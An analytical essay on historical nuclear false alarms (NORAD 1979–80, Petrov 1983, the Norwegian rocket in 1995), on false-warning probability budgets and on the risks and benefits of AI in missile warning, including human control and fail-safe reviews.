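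NORAD's own screens stayed clear because the fault affected only outgoing messages, which its staff could not see. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, duty officers suspected an error from the beginning because the displays of direct sensor data were blank. Hart and Goldwater add that the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. Even so, SAC's alert lasted about half an hour. The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A software fix meant to catch it failed, and crews started their engines again.

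NORAD then changed the format of the line test and added a display of outgoing messages. With the old format, a broken part produced a value that looked like a real measurement, as it did in the image detectors that used a score of 0.0 to mean "failed".

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began in the sensor, which registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow, at a time of high tension over new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Satellites indicated five American missiles, one after another (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Petrov reported a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing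 unusual.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights, but its path resembled that of a missile from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert went as far as President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. It ended when tracking showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

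### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people judged the data correctly and prevented any irreversible step. GAO's 1981 report, which covers both years, found that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985, GAO testified to Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These conclusions are compatible because a crisis or a hasty alert is still several decisions away from a launch.

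The date of the best-known story from these alarms is uncertain. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a 3 a.m. phone call warning of 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from waking President Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. The date matters for judging the danger because the 1979 display showed a realistic attack, while the 1980 displays contradicted each other.

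The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* credits Petrov with possibly preventing all-out nuclear war. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if officers had told them an attack was under way. Sceptics reply that Petrov's job was only to report while others made the decision, and that the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. If they are right, a satellite warning alone would probably not have led to a launch. Experts also disagree about whether Yeltsin considered launching in 1995 or was following a routine procedure.

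Most of the disagreement is about what people would have done next, which no technical record can settle. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, makes the strongest argument against complacency: officers might have reacted much more strongly if one of these errors had coincided with a real Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

### A yearly budget for false warnings

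Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 ambiguous events occur each year and the first check has a 10^-4 probability of mistaking each one for an attack. The chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10% a year. If a second check independently lets through 1% of these errors, the chance falls to about 0.1% a year.

| | First check only | Both checks, if independent |
|---|---|---|
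| False warning per ambiguous event | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least one in a year | 10% | 0.1% |
| At least one in 50 years | 99% | 5% |
| Share of warnings that are true, if a real attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 50% |

If a designer will accept only a 1% chance of a false warning in 50 years, the chance of a false warning per event must be no more than about 1 in 5 million, which is lower than the two checks achieve together.

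Nobody can confirm such a figure by counting errors. The US system went through 3,850 conferences in 18 months without wrongly bringing in the president. If each conference counts as an independent trial, this record supports a false-warning rate of at most about 1 in 1,300 per event, with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of 1 in a million with the same confidence would take 3 million events without an error, or 3,000 years at 1,000 events a year.

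The calculation also leaves out the branch of the fault tree for false information from the warning system's own equipment. This, rather than an ambiguous event, started the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers and communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, and that it had kept no records of this before June 1980. If a second check also let through 1% of these errors, they would cause a false warning in 2% to 3% of years, at least 20 times the figure for ambiguous events.

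Requiring confirmation also increases misses, as does any rule that requires both channels to agree. An enemy could prevent confirmation by disabling either kind of sensor.

### Why a crisis weakens the second check

The second check depends partly on a person's sense of whether an attack is plausible. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in 1979 to the low tension between the two countries. In a crisis, the same officers might expect an attack. They would have some reason to trust a warning more, because an attack would be more likely, but that expectation could also lead them to accept weak confirmation.

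A crisis also brings more real launches, from exercises, shows of force and conventional strikes. Two kinds of sensor can confirm that a missile exists, but not what it carries or why someone launched it. Both would have confirmed the Norwegian rocket. The Soviet training launch in March 1980 was also real, and one of its four missiles at first seemed to be on a path that could end in the United States.

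Fighting may also disable a radar or satellite. Operators must then either ignore every warning from the remaining sensor or act on only one kind of evidence. A single cause, such as a cyberattack on shared computers, could also corrupt both channels at once.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a month of crisis brings three times the usual monthly number of ambiguous events, the first check errs ten times as often, and the second check misses 20% of those errors instead of 1%. The chance of a false warning that month is then 5%, about 50 times the chance in a whole calm year. If the chance of a real attack that month were 1%, only about one warning in six would be true.

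Petrov's decision shows that a second check can still work when tension is high. But it is a single case, and the rule that nobody attacks with five missiles would cause a real attack of that size to be dismissed as a false alarm.

### Designing without a safe state

A missile warning system must keep working when parts of it fail, because neither an alarm nor silence is a safe default. No alarm threshold solves this problem, but a reversible first response to a warning limits the harm of an error. Hart and Goldwater use this reasoning to defend SAC's decision to start bomber engines. The aircraft would have had only minutes to escape, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps to send them to attack.

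Even a protective step can be dangerous if the other side sees it. When journalists asked in 1980, a US defense official could not rule out that Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own and start a chain reaction.

In 1979 and 1980, the fallback that worked was sensor data that had not passed through the failed equipment. Software that merges every feed into one assessment could remove this protection, so officers need to keep a direct view of the sensor data. NORAD's other fallback in 1980 was a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, but it lacked some displays for detailed attack assessment.

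Procedures cannot cover every case. In October 1979, a radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off the coast of Oregon. Odom (1979) reports in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have called in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the nation's top general. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was the falling rocket body, so the officer was right to hold back. In a real attack, however, the same hesitation could have used up the four or five minutes that remained.

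False alarms also affect the next decision. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who recognised false data so well could have handled a real attack that began with false data. Testers can examine both problems in exercises, but participants usually know they are not deciding whether to start a war.

### AI in missile warning in late 2026

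US missile warning already uses learned components. In September 2025, the Space Force accepted a new ground system called FORGE for operational use (Oxford, 2025, *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*). Its contractor says that the processing software uses AI and machine learning throughout and that this makes the system much more sensitive. Greater sensitivity reduces misses but can add to the ambiguous events that people have to resolve.

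*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a 2024 Northrop Grumman project that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) lists tools that help missile warning operators identify the threats they are tracking.

The Pentagon also wants AI for assessment. In September 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that combines radar, satellite images, video and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. The alerts may feed automated workflows as well as human analysts. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the request allows a delay of at most five seconds, preferably two, and calls for "significant" improvements in accuracy over existing systems. A safety requirement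 would also need limits on misses and false alarms, and a test of whether the confidence scores are calibrated.

| Task | Question | Evidence for testing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is this a missile, and where is it going? | Test launches, space launches and missiles fired in conventional wars | Filtering of false tracks |
| Assessment | Is it a nuclear attack? | Exercises and a few past false alarms | The planned alerts with confidence scores |
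| Advice | What should leaders do? | Simulations and war games | Proposed software that argues for restraint |

Some companies try to predict launches before they happen. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Rhombus Power's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That is an overall accuracy of 78%, which does not show the miss rate or the false-alarm rate for launches. Accuracy at that level would also be a very poor basis for striking a missile on the ground.

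Distribution shift affects even detection, because the sensors are changing. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of a programme that began in the 1970s. The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* describes an internal report that warned of a high probability that critical defects in a new satellite network would appear only in orbit. A model trained on data from older satellites needs new tests before anyone relies on it with data from the new satellites.

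### Can AI expose a false alarm?

Sankaran proposes an AI adviser, trained on past false alerts, that would look for evidence that a warning is false and so give leaders grounds for restraint. Agahi suggests that AI could also detect unusual sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. Both uses are good in principle, since anyone who compared the displays with the sensors could see the errors of 1979 and 1980.

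Past false alarms are few and had different causes, so a model that had learned to recognise the exercise data that caused the 1979 alarm might not have recognised the faulty chip that caused the 1980 alarms. Written rules could have caught both errors by checking whether the sensors and displays agreed.

An adviser that argues for restraint can also be wrong about a real attack. Suppose it objects to 90% of false warnings and 10% of real ones. An objection then multiplies the odds that the warning is false by nine. Developers could roughly estimate the 90% from false warnings, but they could only guess the 10%, because there are no real attacks to test on.

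Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that set policy on autonomous weapons, argued in a January 2025 debate that AI would fail in a crisis (Breaking Defense, *ChatNC3*). He said that no training data exist for nuclear war and that AI copes badly with situations unlike its training. A system might work well for years in peacetime, so that people come to trust it, and then fail when a crisis occurs. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge.

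General-purpose models have become much better at unfamiliar problems since that debate, so the claim that AI cannot adapt is now too strong. But there is still no way to measure a model's error rate in nuclear crises that have not happened. This problem affects assessment and advice most. Detection is easier to test because a rocket motor burns in much the same way in a test launch as in an attack.

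A missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, and Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who opposed Scharre in the debate, argued that faster analysis would leave the president more of that time. Messmer also thinks that AI could reduce the risk of escalation if it lengthens decision time. Tamburrini objects in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (2023) that people must verify the output, which may take as long as the software saves. If an assessment arrives three minutes earlier but needs four minutes of checking, leaders lose a minute. The benefit is therefore greatest for outputs that people can check quickly, such as a missile track displayed beside the radar data.

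### Is human control of the launch decision enough?

Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear arms control, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI belongs throughout nuclear command and early warning, as long as the president decides whether to use the weapons. Human control prevents a software error from launching missiles by itself. People also caught machine errors under pressure during the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

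The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that human control is necessary but not sufficient. AI can influence how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and judge an enemy's intentions before they decide anything. If it also shortens the time they have to decide, they may have to rely on it to keep up. Sankaran quotes a similar concern from the physicist Richard Garwin, that warning systems already leave a leader little to do except endorse what the sensors indicate.

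The Nuclear Threat Initiative has the better argument about warnings. The officers in 1980 could reject the warnings on their screens because they had separate sensor data. The commanders in the Chinese ship case kept the final decision but may not have known that the key claim came from a chatbot. Human control protects against a wrong assessment only if people know where the assessment came from and have the means and time to check it.

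The official US commitment partly addresses this. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in ChinaTalk, promises to keep a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warnings and advice, though the sentence does not specify what the person must be able to check. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year.

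In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, calls this a simpler and less expansive statement, not an agreement. Compliance is also hard to verify because countries keep their militaries' use of AI secret. Messmer proposes that all nuclear-armed states affirm the same principle, jointly or in separate national statements.

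### What a fail-safe review could test

The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for nuclear fail-safe reviews because commitments are not evidence that a system works as promised. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of how well a country's nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to have a new generation of reviews that cover AI. It warns that older reviews may have assumed that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

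Reviewers could base tests on past false alarms. They could feed simulated attack data and corrupted messages into a copy of the current system and measure how long officers take to find the error. They could repeat the exercise with one kind of sensor missing and with a scenario in which war seems likely. They could also trace every AI-generated statement in a warning to its source and count equipment faults as well as false sensor detections.

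A review should examine the organisation too. In 1980, four Air Force commands shared management of the warning system, and Hart and Goldwater recommended putting its resources under one commander. They also wanted to keep the people who decide whether an attack is happening separate from those who would respond to it. An AI system that both assesses a threat and recommends a response would weaken that separation.

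### More time instead of better detection

Governments can also reduce the harm of a false warning by allowing more time before they must act on it. Someone who must decide within five minutes depends heavily on the warning system, while someone who can wait an hour will know whether the missiles arrived. Waiting reveals a false warning whatever its cause, including errors that no developer foresaw, and would have revealed every false alarm described here.

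One proposal is to take US land-based missiles off high alert, so that nobody could launch them almost instantly. Blair argued that planning to launch while under attack had weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Sankaran cites Fred Iklé, a former US arms control official, who thought only a fool would promise a completely safe and reliable system for launching on warning.

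Waiting is dangerous if the warning is true. Missiles in known silos might not survive, and Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. The Soviet Union addressed that danger with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system designed to make retaliation possible even if the country's leaders were dead. It reduced the pressure to launch early, but it left the decision to a few officers in a bunker and relied heavily on automation.

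Delay is therefore easiest for a country confident that enough of its weapons and leaders would survive an attack. For many nuclear powers, that confidence depends on submarines that an enemy cannot find. Tamburrini warns that AI-guided vessels might become able to trail these submarines. Retaliation would then be less certain, and countries could lose more decision time than they gained from faster AI warnings.
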